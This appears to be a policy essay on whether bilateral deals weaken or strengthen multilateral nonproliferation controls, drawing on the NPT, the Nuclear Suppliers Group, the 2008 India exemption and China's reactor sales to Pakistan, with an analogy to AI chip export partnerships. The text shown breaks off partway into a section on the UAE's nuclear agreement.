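# Do Bilateral AI Partnerships Weaken or Strengthen International Controls on Dangerous Capabilities?

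## How treaties, supplier groups and bilateral deals control a dangerous technology

On 18 November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an AI partnership and said they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the nuclear declaration made American companies the kingdom's preferred suppliers, and the AI memorandum gave Saudi buyers access to "world-leading American systems". In the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary and Saudi Arabia's Energy Minister Announce Deal* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "bilateral safeguard agreements" and a firm commitment to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Davenport (2025), in *U.S., Saudi Arabia Announce Nuclear Cooperation*, noted that the terms, including whether Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium, remained unclear.

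Both are bilateral deals, meaning agreements between two governments that set terms of access for one named country. The nuclear deal had to fit among general rules that states had been building for more than fifty years, while very few such rules existed for the AI deal. Governments are still working out what common limits, if any, they will accept on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models may be able to find flaws in critical software or help someone build a weapon. It is unclear whether bilateral deals make common limits harder or easier to reach. Nuclear technology offers a long record on this question, because its exporters have worked with a treaty, a suppliers' club and bilateral agreements at the same time since the mid-1970s.

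### The treaty and its inspectors

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the broadest multilateral control, meaning a limit that many states accept under common rules, on nuclear technology. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire such weapons. In exchange, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

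Article III requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. These are known as comprehensive or full-scope safeguards. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare a plant's records with those reports and verify the stock. They also take environmental samples and install seals and surveillance equipment, as the IAEA describes. The purpose is to detect diversion, which means moving nuclear material from a declared peaceful use into weapons.

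An audit of declared material can miss a plant that nobody declared. Secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed this gap and led to a remedy, according to Davenport (2026) in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. By September 2026, 160 states had signed it and 146 had brought it into force, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2026) in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for the US Congress. The protocol affects what inspectors can conclude. In 2024, 137 states had both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol in force, and the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material.

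Members could in principle write the protocol into the treaty, but Article VIII makes amendment close to impossible. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board. Members have failed to agree even on a joint statement at their last three five-yearly conferences, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

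The treaty also left a gap in its rules on sales to countries outside it. Under Article III, members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved, but this condition does not apply to the rest of the buyer's programme. This matters little for NPT members, because inspectors already cover everything they declare. A country outside the treaty, however, could buy a reactor under inspection and run another without inspection.

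### The suppliers' club

In May 1974 India showed how nuclear exports could help a country develop a bomb. It set off what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it and that ran with heavy water from the United States. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) uses American records to trace the response. Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", and authorised secret talks among the main exporters. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

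France was reluctant to join. It had refused to sign the NPT, it sold nuclear equipment, and its diplomats did not want poorer countries to see them as part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. American officials thought that Japan and West Germany would probably stay out if France did, so Kissinger promised the French foreign minister that the group would act only by consensus. This persuaded France to join, but it also let France block stricter common rules. Canada wanted to require buyers to accept full-scope safeguards. France objected, and the United States stayed out of the dispute to avoid isolating France. The first guidelines left out the requirement. They contained a "trigger list" of goods whose export requires IAEA safeguards, and called for restraint in selling the most sensitive technology.

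The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly over this dispute, and resumed only after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. At Warsaw in April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992), by then 27 countries, declared full-scope safeguards "a necessary condition for all significant, new nuclear exports" to states without recognised nuclear weapons. It made one narrow exception, for items essential to the safe operation of existing plants. The condition closed a gap in Article III, which had let a country outside the treaty buy a reactor by putting only that reactor under inspection. Such a country now had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection.

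Still, the NSG is a loose body. The group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes 48 participating governments with no formal secretariat and guidelines that are not legally binding. Each government writes the guidelines into its national rules and decides its own export licences. The group changes its rules by consensus, so any member can block a change, including one that exempts a particular country from a rule. In 2008 all the members agreed to an exemption for India. But the group does not vote on individual sales, so it has no way to stop a member that insists its own sale fits the guidelines.

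### American 123 agreements

Below the treaty and the club sit the contracts between governments. American law has the most elaborate version. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must conclude an agreement with a country before it exports reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. Kerr and Nikitin set out nine conditions for buyers without recognised nuclear weapons. Among other things, the buyer must

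- accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, and keep safeguards on American supplies in perpetuity;
- use nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose;
- obtain American consent before passing material on;
- obtain American approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for the core of a bomb. The Act does not require a buyer to give them up entirely. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends safeguards, the United States may demand its goods back.

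Congress then has 90 days to review the text. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. The president may waive a condition on national security grounds, but an agreement with a waiver takes effect only if both houses vote for it. Every agreement now in force went through without such a waiver, although Congress passed a separate law in 2006 that lifted some of the requirements for India. The nine conditions do not include the Additional Protocol. A 2019 law delays agreements with countries that lack it until 90 days after the president sends Congress a report justifying the deal. Of the governments with a 123 agreement, only Argentina and Brazil have not signed the protocol.

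A 123 agreement is thus a bilateral deal built largely on multilateral institutions and rules. It relies on IAEA inspectors and takes its definition of a nuclear-weapon state from the NPT. Rules also pass from bilateral deals to multilateral ones. Congress made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear agreements in 1978, fourteen years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same at Warsaw.

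### The counterparts in AI

In AI the goods under control are mostly chips, the specialised processors that supply compute, the processing power for training and running models. Thousands of them are housed together in data centres, which, like reactors, are large, expensive and need a lot of cooling. A government can license chip exports by the shipment, much as it does reactor parts. But a customer who could never import the chips may be able to rent them and run work on them from abroad. Access to models is harder still to control in this way. A company can cut off users of a model it keeps on its own servers, but no licence can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Saudi partnership involves several of these issues. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) quotes the State Department on "the supply of advanced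 semiconductors" and the building of AI infrastructure. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025), the resulting clusters should serve local, regional and global demand. An exporter therefore has to consider who uses the chips as well as who owns them, and diversion in AI means passing on either the goods or their use to someone the exporter did not authorise. These deals are not backed by a treaty like the NPT, and no agency counts chips as the IAEA counts uranium.

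### How one deal can weaken a general rule

A general rule holds partly because exporters can give every buyer the same answer. Suppose exporters sell reactors only to countries that open every nuclear site to inspection, and then make an exception for an imaginary country, Norvia, which keeps one laboratory closed. Norvia's neighbour, which also has a closed laboratory, can now argue for the same exception. This is the precedent effect, in which one country's special terms become grounds for others to demand or grant the same. In nuclear trade, the words "without discrimination" in Article IV give such demands some appearance of a legal basis. If every exporter refuses the neighbour, the rule has survived, so the evidence that the exception weakened it would be a second sale on Norvia's terms.

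Exporters also compete, and a buyer can shop for the weakest conditions. If two countries make equally good AI chips and only one insists on inspecting the data centres that use them, it may lose contracts to the other until it drops the inspections. In March 1974, two months before India's nuclear test, American officials worried that suppliers would ignore common safeguards if they feared "that France will undercut them", according to the National Security Archive. The Warsaw meeting produced a partial defence for dual-use goods, those with both nuclear and other uses. A government that refuses a licence notifies the others, and they consult it before approving the same kind of transfer. Governments can also use competition to justify a lenient deal, arguing that the buyer would otherwise turn to a supplier that asks for less. De Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With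 Saudi Arabia*, reports that the American agreement could limit the stakes of China and Russia in the kingdom's nuclear industry. The strength of this argument depends on what the rival would offer, which outsiders seldom get to see.

Access also gives a government leverage, which it can use up too early. If an exporter shipped Norvia ten years' worth of chips in return for investment, and two years later asked it to join an accord on testing frontier models, Norvia would already have what it wanted. An exporter may also use its leverage for an unrelated purpose. In July 2026, the day after Wright signed the Saudi nuclear agreement, President Trump made its approval depend on the kingdom's joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Davenport reports no Saudi response. How much leverage an exporter keeps depends on how the goods are delivered, because a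 buyer that receives everything at once has much less to lose. Each American nuclear export needs a licence, and the United States keeps the right to demand the goods back, so it retains some leverage.

### How one deal can strengthen it

Two governments can agree on conditions that would never pass a body of 48 governments working by consensus, because they need nobody else's consent. An exporting government might allow sales of Norvia chips only if the buyer logs every customer who rents them, though no international rule mentions customer logs. The United Arab Emirates accepted a similar nuclear condition in 2009, when it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its own soil. Such a condition binds one country, so it strengthens international controls only if other countries accept it too or if that country was the main concern.

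A deal can also bring a country outside a treaty under some of its rules. Suppose Norvia, which has not joined the NPT, opens nine of its twelve reactors to IAEA inspectors in return for imported fuel. The other three can go on making plutonium for weapons, perhaps with domestic uranium that the imports have freed up. Whether the deal is a gain depends on what Norvia would have done without it, which can only be guessed. The founding of the NSG was a similar bargain. Kissinger's promise of consensus brought in a major exporter from outside the treaty, but the group's standard was weaker as a result.

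A condition that appears in enough separate deals may become a common rule. If the main chip-making countries each wrote the same security audit into twenty contracts, a later group guideline would only have to record what everybody already did. Full-scope safeguards took something like this path. American law made them a condition of nuclear exports in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made them common policy in 1992. But bilateral practice does not fully explain the change, since the American condition had been in place for fourteen years before the group adopted it. The group's own history points to a 1990 recommendation from an NPT review committee, and the National Security Archive points to the shock of Iraq.

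### Telling the effects apart

A single deal can have several of these effects. Norvia's nine open reactors put more of its programme under inspection but also give its neighbour a precedent. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on what other governments do afterwards, and that can take years to become clear.

Five questions help to compare deals. The first is which general rule existed when the two governments signed. A deal cannot breach a rule that does not exist, though it may make one harder to agree on later. The second is what the deal changed, judged against that rule rather than the press release. The third is who approved it, because an exemption carries very different weight when it comes from a president acting alone, a legislature or a supplier group working by consensus. The group's approval may also set a stronger precedent because it follows the rule's own procedure. The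 fourth is who later claimed the same terms and whether anyone granted them. The fifth is what changed that can be counted, such as the number of reactors under inspection, protocols in force, or chips delivered or missing.

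## The 2008 nuclear exemption for India and what followed

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards shut India out of almost all nuclear trade. India tested weapons again in 1998 and was unwilling to let inspectors into the plants that supplied its bombs. In September 2008 the group agreed to let its members sell to India anyway. No other country has received an exemption of this kind, and enough time has passed to check most of its supporters' and opponents' predictions.

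### The bargain of July 2005

The exemption began as a bilateral deal. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that India should enjoy the same benefits as other states with advanced nuclear technology. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies "to adjust international regimes" so that India could buy reactors and fuel. Singh promised in return that India would

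- separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civil ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol for the civil facilities;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear testing;
- work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it;
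- bring its export controls into line with those of the NSG and of a similar club for missile technology.

Bush had promised to change a rule that the United States shared with more than forty other governments. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation* reported that the promise broke with nearly three decades of American policy and drew a mixed reaction from the American and foreign politicians whose agreement he would need.

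Much of the Indian list required little change from India. It had not tested since 1998. When Singh reported to parliament the following year, his government listed the testing moratorium, the new export controls and the restraint on enrichment sales among commitments it had already fulfilled. The new commitment was to accept inspections, and the hard question was how much of India's nuclear programme they would cover.

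### Fourteen reactors out of twenty-two

India had built its weapons programme out of its power programme, so there was no obvious boundary between the two. The government set one in *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006), classifying each facility by whether inspections there would harm national security. The plan left facilities inside larger strategic sites off the civil list, even if they did no military work. Connection to the public grid did not affect a reactor's classification, so reactors on the military side could keep supplying household electricity.

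On this basis India offered fourteen of the twenty-two power reactors it was running or building for international inspection, in stages up to 2014. It kept back the other eight, along with two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the enrichment plants and most of the reprocessing plants also remained outside inspection. India agreed to close CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 explosion, and shut it on 31 December 2010.

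Ministers assured the Parliament of India (2006) that the country would "not be constrained in any way in building future nuclear facilities", military or civilian. India would put future civil reactors under safeguards, but it alone would decide which reactors were civil.

Both governments promoted the plan by saying it would raise the share of India's nuclear generating capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65%. This overstates the deal's effect. Six of the fourteen reactors already had safeguards or were going to have them, including two large Russian units then under construction at Kudankulam, which account for much of the increase. The deal added eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each. Those eight make up about 26% of the capacity planned for 2014. The other six make up about 39%, which would have been under safeguards without any deal.

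### What Congress waived, and on what condition

American law still forbade the trade. In December 2006 Congress passed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, which let the president exempt a 123 agreement with India from the requirement of full-scope safeguards. He could also waive the rule that cuts off countries engaged in weapons work, and disregard anything India had done before 18 July 2005, including its 1998 nuclear tests. Congress kept the penalty for a future test and limited sales of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water equipment to a few multinational or specially designed projects.

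Before using these powers, the president had to certify seven things. India needed a credible separation plan, a safeguards agreement ready to sign and substantial progress on an Additional Protocol, among other steps. The last requirement was a consensus decision by the NSG to permit the sales. Congress thus made the bilateral agreement wait for approval from the multilateral body whose rule it would otherwise have broken. Congress was less strict about India's weapons programme. The act contains a policy of encouraging India not to increase its production of fissile material at uninspected plants, but the president did not have to certify that India had complied.

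### A safeguards agreement that India can extend

Negotiators settled the text of the 123 agreement in July 2007, but domestic opposition in India delayed it for a year. Singh's coalition depended on communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal, and they withdrew their support in July 2008 when he took the safeguards agreement to the IAEA. The government narrowly survived a confidence vote on 22 July, and the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August, although Pakistan had voiced strong reservations.

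Unlike the comprehensive agreements of NPT members, the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/754, 2009) limits inspections to listed items. A facility joins the list when India, "on the basis of its sole determination", notifies the agency. Imported fuel and equipment come under safeguards if the supply contract requires it, and so does any plutonium made with them. An unlisted plant can be inspected while it handles such material. The safeguards therefore apply to foreign uranium anywhere in India, but not to Indian uranium in an Indian military reactor.

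The preamble says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop, but nobody defined the phrase, and its meaning has long been disputed. Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, described the measures as unspecified sovereign actions. Critics took this to mean that India could withdraw reactors from inspection if a nuclear test led to sanctions. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told his board that the specific termination clauses overrode the preamble. No supplier has cut India off since, so nobody has had to settle the question.

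### Three days in Vienna

The NSG met twice on the American proposal, in late August 2008 and again from 4 to 6 September. Six governments led the opposition: Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, they wanted to end trade if India conducted another nuclear test and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India demanded a "clean" exemption with neither condition.

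Several things persuaded the six. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement on disarmament and non-proliferation that stressed the country's long-standing commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons (Mukherjee, 2008). The Congressional Research Service found no new commitments in it, yet several governments later cited it as decisive. It seems to have helped them justify their decision at home. The negotiators also changed the draft slightly, so that the exemption rested explicitly on India's commitments.

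Enrichment was easier to settle because the group was already negotiating a general rule that would limit sales of enrichment technology to NPT members. American diplomats could tell the holdouts that this rule would exclude India anyway, so the exemption did not need its own ban.

Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, also lobbied foreign governments by phone throughout the talks. According to an account published by the Pacific Forum (2019), the second day's talks ended at half past two in the morning with only Austria and Ireland still holding out, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. One diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent". John Rood, the chief American negotiator, denied buying anyone's vote and insisted in Senate testimony that the United States had made no side deals (*Statement of John C. Rood*, 2008). Diplomats' complaints about pressure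 do not contradict him, since a phone call from Washington can put pressure on a government without offering it anything.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008), members may sell India controlled nuclear goods for peaceful use in facilities under IAEA safeguards. They must tell one another about the transfers they approve. The group's older call for restraint still applies to enrichment and reprocessing exports. Any member can call a meeting if it sees cause for concern.

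The exemption does not automatically cut off trade if India tests a nuclear weapon. New Zealand declared that it expected a test to make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group could end the trade only by consensus, so a single supplier friendly to India could keep it going. Under American law, a test would end American exports unless the president intervened. The United States therefore faces stricter terms than its competitors, although it pushed hardest for the exemption.

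Congress then set aside the usual waiting period and approved the agreement, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It entered into force on 6 December 2008.

### The case each side made

Supporters argued that inspecting some reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. Rood told the senators that every facility India listed would no longer be available to its weapons programme, and that access to foreign fuel would encourage India to list as many as possible. He expected the safeguarded share to reach 80% if India expanded its industry as planned. He also counted as gains the coming Additional Protocol and the alignment of India's export controls with the NSG's. Rice called the decision a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Singh (2008) said in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that it ended decades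 of isolation and recognised India's good record.

Opponents answered that India had received the main reward for joining the NPT without joining it. On the day of the vote, the Arms Control Association predicted "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" whose harm would last for decades, in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). A few weeks earlier, its *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2008) had pointed out that India was not committing to full-scope safeguards, a meaningful Additional Protocol, a binding ban on tests, or a halt to making weapons material. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a campaign group, went further in its statement, arguing that the exemption violated the NPT itself.

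That last charge is hard to sustain, because the exemption keeps the safeguards that Article III requires on supplied goods and waives only the NSG's own broader safeguards requirement. The political objection still stands, because countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful technology saw a country that had kept them receive much the same access.

The two sides disagreed about what India would have done without the exemption. Rood argued that it would have stayed isolated and kept eight more reactors closed to inspectors, while his critics thought that India, short of uranium, might have accepted stricter terms. Later events cannot settle this disagreement, but they do show which of the promised and feared effects occurred.

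### Reactors under inspection

India kept to its timetable for placing reactors under safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* (2020), India listed its first eight power reactors in October 2009 and the last two of the promised fourteen, at Narora, in December 2014. It listed two reactors at Kakrapar two years early.

Between 2017 and 2019 India went beyond the fourteen and added six more reactors, then under construction. By August 2020 the list held twenty power reactors and nine other facilities, mostly fuel plants and stores. Two of the six new reactors are Russian and would have needed safeguards in any case. The other four are Indian designs of 700 megawatts each, which India could have kept off the list. This is the best evidence for Rood's argument about incentives, because only listed reactors can burn imported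 uranium.

The original eight, with a combined capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts, have stayed outside safeguards. A July 2026 news report, *India's Nuclear Ambitions* (2026), puts the country's total at 8.78 gigawatts, so inspectors now cover roughly 73% of it, above the promised 65% but below the 80% Rood hoped for. But capacity is a poor measure of what matters for weapons, because a few small reactors can supply an arsenal. The two breeders, the military research reactor Dhruva and the main enrichment plants remain closed to inspectors.

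India also concluded an Additional Protocol, which was circulated in July 2014, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It requires much less of India than the model version would. India reports nuclear exports and makes visits easier for inspectors, but it does not let them look for undeclared activity. The Arms Control Association had expected as much in 2008, when it called such a protocol "largely symbolic" for a country with an open weapons programme. India's record on export controls is better. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, and the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group over the following two years.

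### Uranium, electricity and the freed-up fuel

Imported uranium relieved an urgent fuel shortage. In 2008–09 Indian reactors ran at about half their capacity because the country's mines could not supply enough uranium. The French company AREVA delivered 300 tonnes under a contract of December 2008. Russia and Kazakhstan signed supply contracts early in 2009, and Canada and others followed. Nuclear output rose from about 15 billion kilowatt-hours in 2008–09 to 32 billion three years later and about 57 billion in 2024–25. New reactors and new Indian mines account for some of this increase, but the rapid early recovery is consistent with the arrival of foreign fuel.

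Critics' main worry about weapons was that foreign uranium for India's civil reactors would let India send its own ore to reactors outside inspection. An Indian reactor of 220 megawatts uses about 40 tonnes of natural uranium a year at full power, so the eight reactors that India moved to the civil side would use around 320 tonnes, more than all Indian mines produced in 2008.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what India could do with the uranium. Weapons need far less uranium than power stations, so a government facing a shortage would probably have supplied its weapons programme first and accepted less electricity. India's power stations were half idle in 2008, which suggests it was doing roughly that. If so, the imports mostly increased electricity generation. They also spared India a choice between weapons and electricity that would have become more painful every year, and so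 removed some of the pressure to limit its arsenal.

### Warheads in India and Pakistan

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had 60 to 70 nuclear warheads and Pakistan had 60 in January 2008. Its estimates for January 2026 are 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan (SIPRI, 2026). Over the latest year, India's total rose by ten and Pakistan's did not change, according to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026).

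Both arsenals have almost tripled, each growing by an average of six or seven warheads a year. These numbers don't show what effect the exemption had. Neither government publishes its stockpile, and SIPRI warns that its newest figures replace all its earlier ones, so a comparison across eighteen years mixes different methods. Pakistan, which got no exemption, expanded its arsenal at nearly the same pace as India. That could mean that the deal made little difference, or that it helped India build and Pakistan kept up. India also had other reasons to build, above all China, whose arsenal SIPRI now puts at 620 warheads. The figures do rule out any claim that the deal restrained India's arsenal.

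### The stalled treaty on weapons material

A treaty to end the production of fissile material would have done more than the separation plan to limit India's arsenal, and India had promised to work for one. Such a treaty would be negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. In May 2009 they adopted a work programme that included these negotiations. Pakistan then blocked the programme and has held up the talks ever since.

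Pakistan's diplomats have tied the refusal to the exemption. They argue that a ban on new production would freeze India's larger stocks of material, just when foreign uranium had made it easier for India to add to them. This is a direct and documented harm from the deal, since Pakistan was left out of it and used its veto in another forum.

The deal was not the only obstacle. The conference had agreed on a mandate for the treaty in 1995 and had hardly used it. For several years the Bush administration opposed any treaty with verification, while China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space. Pakistan also has a reason to oppose the treaty that does not depend on the deal, since it started later than India and holds less plutonium. The exemption gave Pakistan a better argument and perhaps made it more determined, but it is doubtful that the treaty would exist even if the exemption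 had not been granted.

### Tighter rules on enrichment, and a closed door

The expectation that had eased the vote in Vienna came true. In June 2011 the NSG agreed on criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, including one that India cannot meet, which is that the buyer be an NPT member in good standing. Another criterion can be met with either an Additional Protocol or a regional inspection arrangement, an alternative that suits Argentina and Brazil. Indian officials protested that the group was taking back part of what it had granted.

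The 2011 rule is the clearest case in this history of a special deal helping to strengthen a common control, although only for one narrow class of goods. Members had been discussing the criteria for years before 2008, but the deal raised the political stakes. Howard Berman, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, agreed to support a quick vote only after Rice promised to make such a ban her "highest priority" in the group. Reluctant governments accepted the exemption partly because they expected to get stricter rules on enrichment.

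India has not been admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still has 48 members, as it did when India applied in May 2016. The Obama administration had announced its support for India's membership in November 2010. Pakistan applied within days of India. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members must belong to the NPT, and some smaller states wanted the group to agree on common criteria for countries outside the treaty before considering any one applicant.

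The two applications also show a precedent effect, because Pakistan asked for whatever India might get. The group has admitted neither. Because it decides by consensus, if India joined first, it could permanently veto Pakistan, and China has strong reason to prevent that. The 2008 exemption was possible because no member was then willing to fight for a comparable client seeking the same treatment. By 2016, China was willing to do so for Pakistan.

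### American reactors that nobody has built

American advocates had also argued that the deal would bring business to American companies. In September 2008 India's foreign secretary wrote that India intended to build American reactors at two sites, with a combined capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. That is more than India's entire nuclear fleet produces in 2026. No American company has yet built any of these reactors.

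Liability was the main obstacle. In August 2010 India's parliament passed a law that let a plant's operator seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident. Most countries hold the operator solely liable. Westinghouse signed a preliminary memorandum in 2012, and the American and Indian governments announced plans for six of its reactors in 2016, but no construction contract followed. French plans for six large reactors stalled too. Russia, which had a site and a working relationship from before the exemption, kept building at Kudankulam. Nuclear Engineering International's *India and Russia strengthen nuclear cooperation* describes a plan for twelve Russian units in all.

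In December 2025 India replaced the old law with the SHANTI Act, which reduces suppliers' liability and allows private companies into the industry. By August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026), American firms were preparing comments on the draft rules. Sales may follow, but for eighteen years the United States has borne the diplomatic burden of the exemption while Russia, Kazakhstan, France and Canada have done most of the trade. The Congressional Research Service had identified the reason by 2012. The decision left trade with India "almost entirely up to individual governments", so the United States could not reserve the benefits for itself or attach conditions to other countries' sales.

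### China's reactors in Pakistan

The clearest candidate for a precedent effect is China's sale of several reactors to Pakistan, which, like India, refuses full-scope safeguards. The reactors China sold are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's plutonium reactors at Khushab are closed to inspectors. The sales therefore comply with Article III of the NPT but conflict with the NSG's 1992 rule requiring full-scope safeguards, unless some exception applies.

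China joined the group in May 2004. The guidelines let a new member honour contracts it drew up before joining, so this exception covers a Chinese contract only if it was drawn up before that date.

| Reactor | Contract | Construction began | Connected to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1991 | 1993 | 2000 |
| Chashma 2 | 2004, before China joined | 2005 | 2011 |
| Chashma 3 | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 |
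| Chashma 4 | 2009 | 2011 | 2017 |
| Karachi 2 | 2013 | 2015 | 2021 |
| Karachi 3 | 2013 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | 2023 | 2024 | under construction |

Nobody seriously disputes China's supply of the first two Chashma reactors. China told the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group about Chashma 2 when it joined, and American officials understood that China would supply fuel and support for the two reactors but build no further plants. For Chashma 3 and 4, China has maintained that its cooperation with Pakistan meets its international obligations and that a 2003 bilateral agreement already covered the new units. State Department officials maintained that the sale was inconsistent with China's 2004 commitments and would need its own exemption, which China never requested.

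The rival explanation is that India's exemption made the sale possible. Chinese commentators openly argued that if the United States could change the rules for its partner, China could supply its own. The 2008 decision names only India, so it did not permit the sale. The exemption is more useful for explaining why nobody stopped it. The United States had just spent three years persuading the group that a strategic friendship could justify trade with a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. That left it badly placed to lead a campaign against China, and it did not try.

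Pakistan wanted the reactors before the exemption. Its government adopted a plan for a large nuclear expansion in 2005 and hoped for new Chinese units when President Hu Jintao visited in November 2006, but the visit ended without a reactor deal. In mid-2008 Pakistan announced plans for Chashma 3 and 4. In October, six weeks after the vote in Vienna, its foreign minister said that China had agreed to help build them, and the contract came the next year. The documented binding commitments therefore all came after the exemption in September 2008. China's apparent hesitation between 2004 and 2008 suggests that the rule restrained it somewhat, and the timing of the change fits the precedent argument, though four years is a short period to infer much from.

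The Karachi reactors are harder for China to justify. They are about three times the size of the Chashma units, are on another site, and use a design that Chinese engineers had not finished in 2003. A general promise of cooperation could hardly count as a contract for them. If China could rely on such a promise for Karachi, it could rely on it for any reactor it sells to Pakistan, and it has come close to doing so with the fifth unit at Chashma.

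Yet the precedent argument also weakens with time. By 2013 China's reactor industry wanted a foreign showcase, and Pakistan became the first foreign buyer of its new large design. China had already supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme for decades before the India deal. Other suppliers had also bent the rules before 2008. Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001 under the safety exception, over the objections of nearly all the other members. Without the India deal, China would probably still have sold Pakistan some reactors, perhaps later and against stronger diplomatic opposition.

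No country besides India has obtained a formal exemption. Israel, which is also outside the NPT, circulated general criteria in 2007 under which the NSG might trade with such countries, but the group did not adopt them. Pakistan asked the United States in 2010 for an agreement like India's and did not get one. In practice, the breach consists of China's sales to Pakistan, made on a legal ground that does not mention India, and the group has found no way to challenge them.

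## American nuclear agreements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Australia

India needed the consent of the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group for its exemption. The United States has since made three nuclear deals without asking for the group's consent. All three partners are NPT members without nuclear weapons and have comprehensive safeguards. The United Arab Emirates promised more than the international rules require. Saudi Arabia held out for an agreement without the extra promises Washington had come to expect. Australia intends to keep weapons-grade uranium outside safeguards while the uranium is powering submarines, under a clause no country has used before.

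### The Emirati "gold standard"

The UAE had no reactors when it began talks with the United States, and it decided early on to buy reactors and fuel abroad. The Bush administration signed an agreement in January 2009, just before it left office. The Obama administration signed a new version on 21 May and sent it to Congress the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the review period ended on 17 October, and the agreement entered into force on 17 December, after the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes.

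Under its agreement with the United States, the UAE may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and it accepts the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. The NPT requires neither. Specialists call the combination the "gold standard", although some use the term only for the ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

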